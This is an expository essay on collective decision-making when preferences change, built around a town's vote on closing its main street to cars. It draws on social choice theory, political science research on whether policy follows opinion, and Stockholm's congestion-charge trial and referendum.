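# Collective decisions when preferences change

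## What changes when preferences change, and why does it matter for a group?

Collective decision-making is the process by which a group, such as an electorate, a committee or a town, chooses one course of action for all its members. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists and philosophers, studies the rules groups use to turn many people's wishes into a single choice. Most of these rules are based on the idea that a group decides well when its decision reflects what its members want. But what the members want can change. People learn and grow older, some move away and others take their place, and sometimes the group's decision itself changes what people want. It is then unclear what it would take for a decision to reflect their wishes.

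### Preferences, profiles and rules

Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), describe a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a person and compares one thing with another. Theorists usually assume that a person's comparisons form a ranking that covers every pair of options and is transitive, so someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car also prefers the train to the car.

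A preference profile is the list of all members' rankings at one moment. For a group of *n* people, it is written *P* = (*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), where *R*ᵢ is member *i*'s ranking. A social choice function *f* is a rule that picks an option *f*(*P*) for every possible profile *P*. Majority rule is a familiar example, which picks whichever of two options more members prefer. List (2017) sets out the formal arguments for it in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. One is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every possible profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to votes, meaning that extra support never hurts a winning option and a single changed vote breaks a tie. The Pareto condition is a much weaker requirement, which says only that the group must not choose an option if everyone prefers some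 other available one.

Majority rule can fail to rank three or more options, because majorities can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for ranking three or more options can accept every profile, always produce a proper ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how the members rank those two, and avoid making one member a dictator. For two options, as List notes, majority rule meets all these conditions. The example below uses two options so that Arrow's theorem cannot explain any problem in it.

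A social choice function deals with changing preferences only in the thin sense that it has an answer for every profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the many profiles in Arrow's framework represent preferences that the same people *could* have, each in a different possible world. The framework considers them all because the group must settle on a rule before it knows which profile is the actual one. The profiles therefore don't represent changes over time. Some of Arrow's conditions do link the results at different profiles, but the economist Ian Little objected even to that in 1952. He argued that if tastes change we may expect a new social ranking, but we need not require it to bear any particular relation to the old one. With or without such conditions, the rule gives an output for each profile but doesn't determine which profile to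 put in.

In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) attacks two premises of the standard theory, that people's preferences do not change during the political process and that they do not depend causally on the options open to them. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) criticizes the theory for generally treating earlier decisions as having no effect on what people want later, and attempts to join social choice to sequential decision-making. Theorists of deliberation relax the assumption of fixed preferences a little. In a Deliberative Poll, as List describes it, between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people answer questions on a policy, read balanced briefing papers, spend a weekend in discussion and answer the same questions again. Their opinions tend to change, though they seldom become unanimous. If a vote follows, however, it still uses a single profile of preferences, the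 one people hold after the discussion.

### A town and its main street

Suppose a town's 100 voters reject closing the main street to cars, 55 to 45. If the town closed the street anyway, a year's experience would shift opinion to 60 to 40 in favour. If the street stays open, opinion won't change.

| Decision | Voters who agree with it on voting day | Voters who agree with it a year later |
|---|---|---|
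| Keep the street open | 55 | 55 |
| Close the street | 45 | 60 |

Either decision ends up with majority support. After a year, 60 voters are satisfied if the mayor closed the street and 55 if the mayor left it open, so either way the mayor can claim to have done what the people want. The Pareto condition doesn't help choose between the two, because the town is never unanimous.

Keeping the street open has a majority at both dates and closing it at only one, but this does not decide the matter, since the later majority for the open street exists partly because the town never tried closing it. Adding up satisfied voters does not decide it either, because the result depends on how long one counts and on whether a satisfied voter next year should weigh as much as one today. If we count voting day and the first anniversary, keeping the street open leads by 110 to 105. Adding a second anniversary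 makes the totals level at 165, and adding a third puts closure ahead by 225 to 220.

In the simplest version of the story, 45 voters favour closing the street throughout, 40 oppose it throughout, and the other 15 decide the outcome. These 15 rank the open street first while it is open and the closed street first once they have lived with it, but the ballot records only one of these rankings. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) models such changes by giving each voter a separate ranking for each state of affairs that might be in force. The paper reports no known natural way to reduce these to the single ranking used in the standard theory.

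### What might have happened to the fifteen

Nothing so far explains why they changed, and the figures fit several stories.

One of them, a shopkeeper, values a closed street with brisk trade at 10, a closed street with poor trade at −10 and the open street at 0. On voting day she puts the chance of brisk trade after closure at 30 per cent, so closure is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4 to her, and she votes against it. A year of good takings might raise her estimate to 70 per cent. Closure would then be worth +4 and she would support it, though she values each outcome as she did before. Alternatively, her estimate might stay at 30 per cent while she comes to love the quiet for its own sake, which adds 8 to the value of both closed outcomes. Closure would then be worth 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × (−2) = +4. She would vote for closure in either case, so her second vote would not show whether her estimate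 or her values had changed.

In the first version, the shopkeeper has new information. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formalised this kind of change in 1977, and Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff present his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When someone becomes certain of a fact *A*, the new value of an option *X* is the value that "*X* and *A*" already had for them: *U*_A(*X*) = *U*(*A* ∩ *X*). The shopkeeper already had her later ranking in conditional form, since on voting day she could have said that she would favour closure if trade held up. In the second version she could not have said this, because a fundamental preference changed, one that she does not derive from other preferences together with her beliefs about the facts. News can also *cause* a fundamental preference to change without being a reason for the change, as when a sociable person loses all taste for company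 after a death in the family.

In *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023) distinguish preferences that shift for external reasons from preferences that shift because of earlier decisions. In their examples, a diner who wants a meatless meal on Fridays has the first kind, and a diner who will not eat at the same place twice in a row has the second. These can be called "outside change" and "decision-driven change". If higher petrol prices turned the town against cars, that would be outside change, and so would a shift that came with age. The fifteen changed because of the closure itself, which makes theirs a decision-driven change.

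Elkind and colleagues call decision-driven preferences "adaptive". Philosophers use the same word more narrowly, for a preference that has moved toward what a person has or can get, like that of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. To avoid confusion, this report calls the narrower kind an "adapted preference". A decision can also push people away from what they chose, as with the diner who tires of last night's restaurant. Early experiments in social psychology, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews, found shifts more like the fox's, with people coming to value the option they had picked more and the one they had rejected less.

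We can't tell from the cause of a preference change whether people learned new facts or came to enjoy different things. People can learn facts about trade from a closed street, and the closure can also change what they enjoy. A newspaper article or a birthday could have either effect.

It is also possible that none of the fifteen changed their minds. If fifteen opponents moved away and fifteen keen walkers took their houses, this turnover alone would raise the number of supporters from 45 to 60. On a larger scale, turnover takes the form of cohort replacement, in which older generations give way to successors who grew up under different conditions. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, count it among the important processes behind cultural change. Researchers can use repeated surveys to separate cohort replacement from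 individual change, and both contributed to the move away from traditional views of gender roles in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. A decision can itself cause turnover. If it did so here, the mayor would have 60 satisfied voters partly because some of the people who lost the argument had moved away.

Finally, some movement in the figures may be mere wavering. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* contrasts the theory of generational replacement with a rival theory that many people hold no consistent view of political questions and, when an interviewer asks, make up an answer by borrowing from whichever opinion leaders they have heard. Suppose 20 of the town's voters in effect toss a coin. Two ballots on successive days would then differ by two or three votes on average, although nobody had changed their mind. Wavering on that scale could not plausibly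 produce a swing of fifteen, but it could easily decide a closer vote.

### Do tastes really change?

Some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences change at all. In the classic statement of this view, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains. They thought it pointless to dispute either, because neither changes from one year to the next or differs from person to person. Their reasons were largely methodological. In their view, an economist who attributes behaviour to a change of taste has stopped trying to explain it, while one who assumes fixed tastes must keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones. They conceded that the thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its results.

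People who hear a lot of good music seem to acquire a taste for it. Stigler and Becker instead treat the listener as a producer who makes "music appreciation" out of time and skill. Past listening builds up the skill, so an hour with a string quartet yields more appreciation than it used to. The effective price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it, though their tastes have not changed. A heroin user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the stock of "euphoric capital" and raises the effective price of later euphoria. If demand for euphoria responds little enough to its price, heroin use rises while the amount of euphoria falls.

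The town's fifteen fit this scheme fairly well. Over the year they found the back routes and learned where to park, which made a car-free street easier for them to enjoy. If that is the full explanation, each of them has one unchanging standard for judging both futures, and no individual voter has a conflict between earlier and later preferences to resolve.

Philosophers who think preferences really change reply that Stigler and Becker showed only that a model with fixed tastes can be made to fit such cases, not that it describes the people in them. If preferences are states of mind sustained by the brain, it would be surprising if heroin, which interferes with the brain, left every fundamental preference unchanged. Fixed tastes are not clearly the simpler assumption either. Keeping them fixed requires assuming euphoric capital and suitable demand curves, or describing the options ever more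 finely and assuming that people have beliefs and preferences about all the fine distinctions. These assumptions can be as ad hoc as a change of taste. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff add other evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Behaviour varies with hormones, blood sugar and age, most people remember wanting different things as children, and it is hard to make sense of self-restraint, or of refining one's taste, unless the motives themselves can change.

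Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff also point out that models of belief-driven change face strong constraints, which the town illustrates. Suppose the fifteen know the forecast and believe it. Someone who is sure that further evidence will lead her to judge closure the better option already has reason to judge it better now, leaving aside the inconvenience of the first year. If the fifteen were only going to learn more, they should have voted for closure already. So either they doubt the forecast, or they are reasoning badly, or something other than learning will affect their preferences.

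The assumption that tastes are stable is useful mainly because it makes people check whether information or circumstances have changed before concluding that values have. It seems too strong as a claim about every case. Even if each person's tastes were stable, a group's mix of preferences would still change as members join and leave.

### Two questions

The ballot leaves the town with two questions. The first is which preferences it should combine: those people hold on voting day, those they would hold after a year without cars, those they would hold after another year with cars, or some mixture. The second is how a decision must be related to those preferences in order to reflect them. Suppose the council never counted the votes, and kept the street open only because somebody had mislaid the order for the bollards. Its decision would match the majority's preference on voting day and on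 every anniversary, yet it would be odd to say that the council had followed the people's wishes. A match may therefore not be enough. One candidate for the missing condition is popular control, which requires that the town would have closed the street if its people had come to want that.

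## What must a decision do to follow a preference that moves?

The council that mislaid its order for the bollards did what most voters wanted, but not because they wanted it. Of the three main accounts of what it means to reflect a preference, its decision clearly satisfies only congruence, which is a match between a decision and the majority's preference at a given moment. The second account, responsiveness, requires decisions to move in the same direction as earlier changes in preference, and nobody can tell from a single decision whether a council's decisions do. The third, popular control, requires that the people would get whatever option they came to want, which is unlikely with a council that doesn't count the votes.

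### Matching and moving

Suppose the council decides each year how many hours a week to close the main street. Every voter has an ideal number of hours and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. The median voter is the one for whom as many voters want more hours as want fewer. The median voter's ideal beats any other number in a two-way majority vote, so we can treat it as what the majority wants. Now suppose that ideal alternates between 40 and 60 hours. We can then compare three councils.

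| Year | Median voter's ideal | Council that adds 30 hours | Council that copies last year's ideal | Council that never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 50 |

The council that adds 30 hours changes its decision exactly as opinion changes, but never matches it. The copying council follows what voters wanted, but misses by 20 hours every year because opinion has swung back by the time it acts. The council that never changes its decision ignores the voters but comes closest, missing by 10 hours. If opinion settled at 50, that council would match it exactly for as long as it stayed there.

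Opinion rarely swings like this. If the ideal rose by one hour a year, the copying council would stay only one hour behind. The harm from a delay depends on how fast preferences move compared with how often the group decides.

Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, defines the difference formally. Let *Y* be what a legislator does and *Y*\* what most constituents want. Congruence is greatest when *Y* = *Y*\* and falls as the distance between them grows. Responsiveness is the slope *β* in the equation *Y* = *α* + *βY*\* + *e*, where *α* is a constant and *e* stands for all other influences. The council that adds 30 hours has a slope of 1 and a constant of 30. The slope measures how much decisions change when preferences change, so it can take any value even when decisions are far from what constituents want.

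The same holds for yes-or-no votes, as a small example modelled on Matsusaka's shows. One of two rural legislators votes for a bill that 45 per cent of constituents support, and the other votes against it where 35 per cent do. One of two urban legislators votes for it with 70 per cent support, and the other votes against it with 30 per cent. The gap in support between the yes and the no is 10 points for the rural pair and 40 points for the urban pair. The rural pair is therefore four times as responsive, but its yes vote goes against most constituents, whereas both urban votes follow the majority.

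Responsiveness can even make a match worse. In another of Matsusaka's examples, the minimum wage is $11, and citizens first want $10, then $11. A government that responds dollar for dollar raises the wage to $12, when leaving it alone would have given citizens what they now want.

Matsusaka also checked whether the two measures go together in practice. In 23 American states, citizens can force a referendum on a law passed by the legislature, which lets researchers compare a legislator's vote with the constituents' votes on the same law. Across 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws, 66 per cent agreed with the majority in the legislator's district, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random voting. When Matsusaka calculated both measures for each law in each chamber, responsiveness explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in congruence. North Dakota's Senate in 2015 had the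 highest responsiveness, but only 35.6 per cent of its votes agreed with the district majority. Congruence was 79.6 per cent on laws that voters approved and 48.8 per cent on laws they repealed, yet responsiveness was higher on the repealed laws.

These slopes compare districts at one time, so they don't measure how legislators react when opinion moves, and Matsusaka accepts that responsiveness may be the right thing to study for that question. Changes of preference also complicate the congruence figures, because the referendums took place some months after the legislators voted and the campaigns may have shifted opinion in between. A legislator could have matched the district on the day of the vote but not by the referendum. Matsusaka suggests that, if opinion did shift, the figures measure agreement with the informed preferences of people who had heard the arguments.

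Even if responsiveness is no guide to congruence, it may be evidence that opinion has some influence on policy. A single match between the two can easily be luck, like the council's, but luck is a poor explanation when they move together over many years.

### The public as thermostat

Checking whether policy follows opinion requires knowing what level of policy people want, but surveys often ask whether they want more or less than they have now. A standard American question asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on, say, defence, so the answer depends partly on what the government already spends. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote this demand for more as *R* = *P*\* − *P*, where *P*\* is the level of policy the public prefers and *P* is the current level. Changes then obey Δ*R* = Δ*P*\* − Δ*P*. Demand for more can therefore fall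 because people want less than before, or because the government provides more while the level they prefer stays the same.

Suppose the town's ideal stays at 60 hours of closure. When the street is closed for 40 hours, the demand is for 20 more. The council raises the hours to 55, and the demand shrinks to 5. The council then raises them to 65, and most voters tell pollsters that the street is closed too much. Every voter still ranks the possible hours as before, although the local paper might well report a backlash.

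Wlezien tested the model on the United States federal budget. He subtracted the percentage of people who said "too much" was being spent from the percentage who said "too little", and compared changes in this figure with changes in the sums Congress set aside between 1977 and 1991. For defence, and across a set of five social programmes, demand for more spending moved in the opposite direction to the sums. No survey recorded people's preferred level of spending, so Wlezien used stand-ins. For defence, he used how far Americans who disliked the Soviet Union outnumbered those who liked it. He thought it would "border on the absurd" to suppose that individuals have an exact budget in mind, and the model requires only that some want more than others. But without a good measure of the preferred level, researchers can't tell from a fall in demand whether that level has changed.

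On some issues it clearly does move. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, applies the thermostat model to partisan issues, which make up most of the questions pollsters ask. It treats issues of cultural shift separately, because opinion on them follows long-term trends as a society's values change. The town's fifteen don't fit the thermostat model either, since living with closure made them favour it.

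Under this model, responsiveness is also easy to mismeasure. A government that responds well removes the demand it was responding to, leaving a lot of policy and little demand for more. A researcher who compared the two at that point could conclude that the government had ignored the public.

### How far policy follows opinion

The best-known evidence that American policy ignores most people comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens. He gathered surveys on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. On proposals where support among people at the 90th and 10th percentiles of income differed by more than 10 percentage points, adoption rose with support at the 90th percentile and had almost no connection with support at the 10th.

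Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, traces this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. In an invented example, the rich favour some proposals more than the poor do. The government adopts 40 per cent of these when 30 per cent of the poor support them, and 50 per cent when 50 per cent do. The rich favour the other proposals less than the poor do, and the government adopts 30 per cent of these when 50 per cent of the poor support them, and 40 per cent when 70 per cent do. In both sets, the adoption rate is 10 points higher where support among the poor is 20 points higher. But if equal numbers of all four kinds are combined, the adoption rate is 40 per cent at every level of support, so the poor appear to have no influence.

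Gilens's data have this structure. Proposals that the rich favour more than the poor do are more likely to pass at any given level of support, and they tend to have less support among the poor. When Enns allowed for the difference between these proposals and the others, the estimated link between support and adoption rose from 0.02 to 0.33 for the poor and fell from 0.46 to 0.31 for the rich.

Enns also simulated a government that followed only the rich, and a corrected analysis still found links of about the same size for both groups, so similar links don't show that the groups have equal influence. Their preferences are so alike, with a correlation of 0.84 across all the proposals, that a government following one group will seem to follow the other. Gilens's data therefore can't show whose preferences policy follows. Enns found that proposals more popular with the public as a whole were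 more likely to become law, even after accounting for what business groups and mass-membership organisations wanted. The estimated link was somewhat stronger for the public than for business, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These comparisons between proposals are good evidence that popularity helps a proposal, but weaker evidence that policy changes when people change their minds. They also don't establish whether policy is congruent with what people want. In 1986, 17 per cent of the richer group and 6 per cent of the poorer group supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. The cut counts among the proposals with the better chance of passing, because the rich favoured it more than the poor did. But as Enns points out, most of the rich opposed the cut, so it is hard to see how its better chance of passing is an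 advantage to them.

Even if policy always followed opinion, that would not prove that opinion caused it. Higher petrol prices might turn voters against cars and separately persuade a council with falling parking income to close the street for longer. Policy and opinion would then change together even if no councillor cared what voters thought. To rule this out, we would need to know what the council would have done if only opinion had changed.

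### Riker's argument that there is no popular will

So far the town has always had a majority preference to follow. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that often no majority preference exists. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) illustrates the problem with a country at war that has three groups of citizens, any two of which make a majority.

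| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End the war | Carry on as now |
| Doves | End the war | Carry on as now | Escalate |
| Centrists | Carry on as now | Escalate | End the war |

One majority would rather escalate than end the war, another would rather end it than carry on, and a third would rather carry on than escalate. Whatever the government does, a majority thinks another course would have been better. A series of votes still produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between escalating and ending the war, escalation wins but then loses to carrying on. If the first vote is between ending the war and carrying on, ending the war wins but then loses to escalation.

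Riker concluded that a people who "speak in meaningless tongues" cannot have a will for voting to discover. In his view, elections can only let voters remove officials from office.

Nobody in this example changes their mind. The cycle is in the preferences people hold at one moment, and Ingham warns against confusing it with a group that repeatedly cycles through policies. He thinks Gerry Mackie, Riker's most thorough critic, confused the two. To show that cycles are not a real problem, Mackie cited experiments in which committees settled on a stable choice, but a committee can settle on one option while a majority still prefers another. Conversely, a government that keeps reversing its policy may be following real changes of preference.

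How often such cycles occur depends a good deal on the kind of choice. When the options lie along a line, like hours of closure, and people prefer whatever is nearer to their ideal, the median voter's ideal beats every other option. But when a group has to divide a budget among three purposes, a similar assumption about preferences implies that there is almost never an option that no majority would reject in favour of another. Even where such an option exists, and with it a popular will, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can destroy it. Ingham admits that there is no conclusive evidence on how common cycles are in real politics, but argues that a theory of democracy should be able to cope with them.

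He also argues that Riker drew the wrong lesson. A country might let anyone stand for office, yet have candidates only from a privileged class, who all hold the same opinions and don't much mind losing. Voters could dismiss their rulers whenever they liked, but only replace them with others who think the same. This would satisfy Riker's test, yet the voters would have no say over policy. Ingham compares citizens to people in a taxi. The driver controls where it goes, even if the driver's preferences are inconsistent and the car goes round in circles. The passenger controls the destination only in the sense that the driver would go wherever the passenger wanted. Citizens who make laws themselves in an assembly are like the driver, while those who elect representatives are like the passenger, so any control voters have over policy must depend on what would happen if they wanted something.

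### The autocrat and the central banker

In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) develops this idea of control, starting with a single ruler. An autocrat appoints the head of the central bank and can dismiss him at any time. The banker wants to keep his job, so he adopts whatever monetary policy he believes the autocrat wants. The autocrat controls monetary policy because the banker would adopt whichever policy the autocrat wanted.

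Now suppose that the autocrat has no opinion about interest rates, and the banker does as he thinks best. If the autocrat formed an opinion and made it known, the banker would still act on it, so the autocrat still has control. Ingham borrows an image from the philosopher Philip Pettit, of a rider who lets the horse go where it will but could turn it at any moment. The rider must want to go somewhere to exercise control, but he can have control without wanting anything in particular. If having control required a preference, the autocrat would gain control of the bank just by forming a view about interest rates, which can't be right.

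Ingham applies the same reasoning to a people. They control policy in some area if they would get whichever policy they collectively willed there. He is answering the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that the people don't rule in a democracy, because most citizens have no definite opinion on most issues and leaders manufacture many of the opinions they do have. On Ingham's account, the people can be permanently indifferent and still have control, provided they are capable of forming a will. An autocrat in a coma and a mountain have no control, because neither can form a will. In a democracy, officials' fear of losing the next election could play the same role as the banker's fear of dismissal, though Ingham's definition doesn't depend on any particular mechanism.

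Ingham argues that control of this kind is worth having, though it may seem thin, and gives the example of a billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves the editors alone. Everyone would agree that the owner controls the paper and that this matters, partly because the owner might not stay indifferent. Control is therefore valuable partly because preferences may change.

Ingham's account explains what was wrong with the council and its bollards. The street would have stayed open even if most voters had wanted it closed. But nobody can observe what would have happened. Long-run responsiveness and officials' incentives are some evidence of control, though neither proves it.

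Once preferences change, a claim that voters control policy must also specify which year's preferences and which year's policy it means. The council that copies last year's ideal gives this year's voters full control over next year's policy but none over this year's. The council that adds 30 hours gives them at most influence, since voters who want 40 hours get 70.

But control doesn't settle what the town should do. Suppose the council would always do what the current majority wanted. Whether it closed the street as an experiment or left it open, the majority would come to support that decision, so the council would keep it. The voters would then have control either way, so control can't be a reason to prefer either decision.

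Pettit asks for more than Ingham does. Pettit regards control as influence that gives a process a direction. Someone waving their arms in a junction influences the traffic, but a police officer directing it controls it. For Pettit, popular control requires citizens to have an equal share of influence and to push the government in a direction that each of them is actually disposed to accept. Ingham (2015) argues in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* that the democracy Pettit describes would achieve something weaker. Its government would have to respect every norm of policy-making that all citizens accept, but its policies could still break a norm that only some of them accept.

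Ingham shows that a change of mind can then have a perverse effect. In one example, a government can choose *x*, *y* or *z*, and prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*. Its two citizens, here called Anna and Ben, both accept a norm of efficiency, which permits all three options, and a norm of equal opportunity, which permits only *x* and *y*. Ben also accepts a norm of merit, which permits only *y*. Because both citizens accept equal opportunity, the government can't choose *z*, so it chooses *x*, which Ben opposes. Ben then replaces merit and equal opportunity with a principle that permits only *x*, so he now approves of the government's choice. But efficiency is now the only norm he shares with Anna, which leaves the government free to switch to *z*, an option Ben has rejected throughout. His coming to accept the policy has caused the government to abandon it. Ingham also proves that a government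 controlled in Pettit's way must either respond perversely in some cases or let a single citizen's attitudes determine its policy.

### When several majorities want different things

Ingham's definition refers to the people's collective will, but there is no collective will in the war example. *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* sets this problem aside. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) addresses it with a formal theory in which majorities can have control even when every option loses to some other option. Ingham's *Rule by Multiple Majorities* argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

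A simple version shows how this could be true, even though it sounds contradictory. In this version, a majority has control if it gets any option that all its members put first. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one member, who can't put two different options first at once, so the two majorities can never make conflicting demands. A government could therefore promise every possible majority the option its members all put first. In the war example, no majority agrees on a first choice, so the citizens, like the indifferent autocrat, have control but no definite will.

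The drawback of this simple kind of control is that it leaves the government free to do as it likes whenever no majority agrees on a first choice. Doves and all-or-nothing voters together form a majority that would rather end the war than carry on, but the promise doesn't require the government to end it, because the two groups disagree about what would be best. A stronger promise, to abandon any policy whenever some majority preferred another, would be impossible to keep when majority preferences form a cycle.

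The argument also depends on the majorities existing at the same time. On voting day, 55 voters want the street open. A year later, 60 would support closing it, including 15 of the original 55 who changed sides. The two majorities want incompatible things, but this does little harm if the council can reopen the street, since each majority can get what it wants in its own year.

### Choices that cannot be undone

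Suppose instead that the town is voting on whether to fell the lime trees along the main street, some of which are two hundred years old. To give each year's voters control, the council must ensure that the trees are felled or standing that year, whichever those voters want. If the town wants the trees felled this year and standing next year, no council can satisfy both demands, because it can't restore the trees once they are felled. A people therefore can't have full control at every date over a matter in which one of the options is irreversible, however good its institutions are.

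It seems that the town had control over the felling and used it, and that its control now extends to fewer things as a result. With the limes gone, it can still decide whether to plant saplings or lay paving. We could instead limit control to the options that remain possible, as Ingham does when he speaks of a taxi's feasible destinations. But then people would keep control after any loss, so long as they could have whatever was left, even if only one option was left.

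The newspaper example suggests why that is a real loss. If control is valuable partly because people's wishes may change, they have a reason not to give up options lightly. A town can reverse a decision about bollards with another referendum, but it can't restore two-hundred-year-old trees after felling them. This reason for caution is hardly decisive, because a rule against felling would take the choice away from the people who want it now, and waiting can be irreversible too. If the limes carry a disease that will reach every other tree in the town by spring, a council that keeps them for next year's voters may leave those voters with no trees.

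## Does a decision reflect people's preferences if it helped to form them?

Stockholm tried something close to the town's experiment. On 3 January 2006 the city began charging drivers to cross a ring around its inner districts, although most residents opposed the idea. The trial ended on 31 July, and in September residents voted to bring the charge back.

Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, explains how Stockholm came to try a policy that most of its people didn't want. Before the 2002 election, the Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls. The party then needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens asked for a full-scale trial in return. Opponents called for a referendum, confident of winning, but it took place only after the trial. Holding the trial first probably mattered. Edinburgh voted on a charge before trying one, and a clear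 majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*.

Eliasson compares surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Yes (%) | No (%) | Don't know (%) | Yes, among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38 | 50 | 11 | 43 |
| 2005, before the trial | 30 | 59 | 10 | 34 |
| 2006, during the trial | 48 | 43 | 8 | 53 |
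| 2007 | 52 | 28 | 19 | 65 |
| 2011 | 57 | 27 | 15 | 68 |

In the referendum, 53 per cent of valid votes were in favour, close to the 54 per cent that ACCESS Magazine (2016) gives for the last poll taken during the trial. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force. Including these votes gives a majority against, but the only neighbouring municipalities that held them were ones where polls already showed a majority against. Support later fell slightly after the charges were revised, according to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*.

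The two big jumps in the last column came from different changes in opinion. Between 2005 and 2006, the yes share rose by 18 points. Between 2006 and 2007, it rose by only 4, and most of that rise may be because the 2007 survey covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher than in the county. But the no share fell by 15 points, and the share of don't-knows rose by 11. Most of the second jump therefore came from people who stopped opposing the charge, not from new supporters. Population turnover can't explain the first jump, because a city's population changes too little in a few months.

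### Why opinion in Stockholm turned

Eliasson found that people's beliefs about the charge's effects changed too little to account for the swing in support. This counts against the usual explanation, which is that people saw the charge work. Traffic across the ring did fall by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent, but people's beliefs about the effects didn't improve between 2006 and 2007. By 2011 those beliefs had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

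Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. Drivers who often paid the charge were always the least keen on it, but their support rose from 15 to 53 per cent, and support rose in every other group too. *The Stockholm congestion charges*, an earlier article that Eliasson co-wrote, gives more weight to the charge's effects on traffic and to people's environmental and political attitudes. The two accounts are compatible, because a belief can explain who supports a policy in a given year without explaining why support grew.

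Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is another possible explanation. Suppose a driver values the time saved on a trip at 10 kronor, the charge is 15 kronor, and losses count double. Introducing the charge then scores 10 − 2 × 15 = −20, and abolishing it scores 15 − 2 × 10 = −5. The driver therefore opposes introducing the charge and later opposes abolishing it, without having learned anything.

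Eliasson favours an explanation from social psychology. Few people have a settled view on road pricing, so they base one on their view of an issue that seems similar. During the campaign, opponents linked the charge to taxes and broken promises, while supporters linked it to the environment. After the vote, politicians spent the revenue on a motorway bypass, which suggested that driving was acceptable, and the debate became calmer and more technical. He concedes that this explanation is partly speculation. Asking voters wouldn't settle the question, because many had forgotten that they ever thought differently. In 2007, only 13 per cent said they had become more positive during 2006, which was less than the rise in the yes vote alone.

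Eliasson ends by asking whether it is ethical to advise politicians to act against popular opinion on the grounds that voters will change their minds later. If it is, planners could treat the fact that preferences change as permission to shape them.

### Manufactured wills and sour grapes

One reason to distrust the later majority is that the politicians who appeal to it may have produced it. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter called the popular will "the product and not the motive power of the political process". He thought typical citizens put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, so politicians and pressure groups can create opinions in them much as advertisers create demand.

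Some of the Stockholm evidence fits this. Before the trial, 39 per cent of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3 per cent positive. Once the trial began, 22 per cent were negative and 42 per cent positive. Voters' views also tended to match those of the party they supported, though Eliasson thinks parties and voters probably influenced each other.

The fox in the fable thinks the grapes are sour because he can't have them, and nobody has to manipulate him into thinking so. If we consult only his preferences, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm. Elster concludes that we can't use the fox's opinion of the grapes to justify keeping them from him. He says such preferences lack autonomy, meaning roughly that irrelevant causes have shaped them. He admits that he can't define autonomy positively, but his list of irrelevant causes includes adapting to what is possible,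 to what other people do and to one's own past. It also includes the opposite urges, such as wanting a fruit because it is forbidden.

In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that existing laws help to form what people want. When a government defends a law on the grounds that people are content with it, their contentment may therefore be an effect of the law.

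In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster distinguishes adapted preferences from respectable changes of mind, because every preference has a history and rejecting them all for that reason would leave none to count. The fox in the fable comes to dislike the grapes without intending to or noticing the change. Someone who trains herself to want only what she can have, as the Stoics advised, changes her preferences on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. He expects it to work mainly by raising her opinion of what she has, whereas the fox lowers his opinion of what he lacks.

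We can sometimes test whether people have learned what they prefer or merely adapted to a lack of options. An adapted preference should tend to change back when the options return. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and has learned which suits her, should go on preferring it wherever she lives. The council could try this test on the town's fifteen by reopening the street. If they went back to favouring cars, they had only got used to the closure, but if they kept asking for the bollards, they had probably learned something from it.

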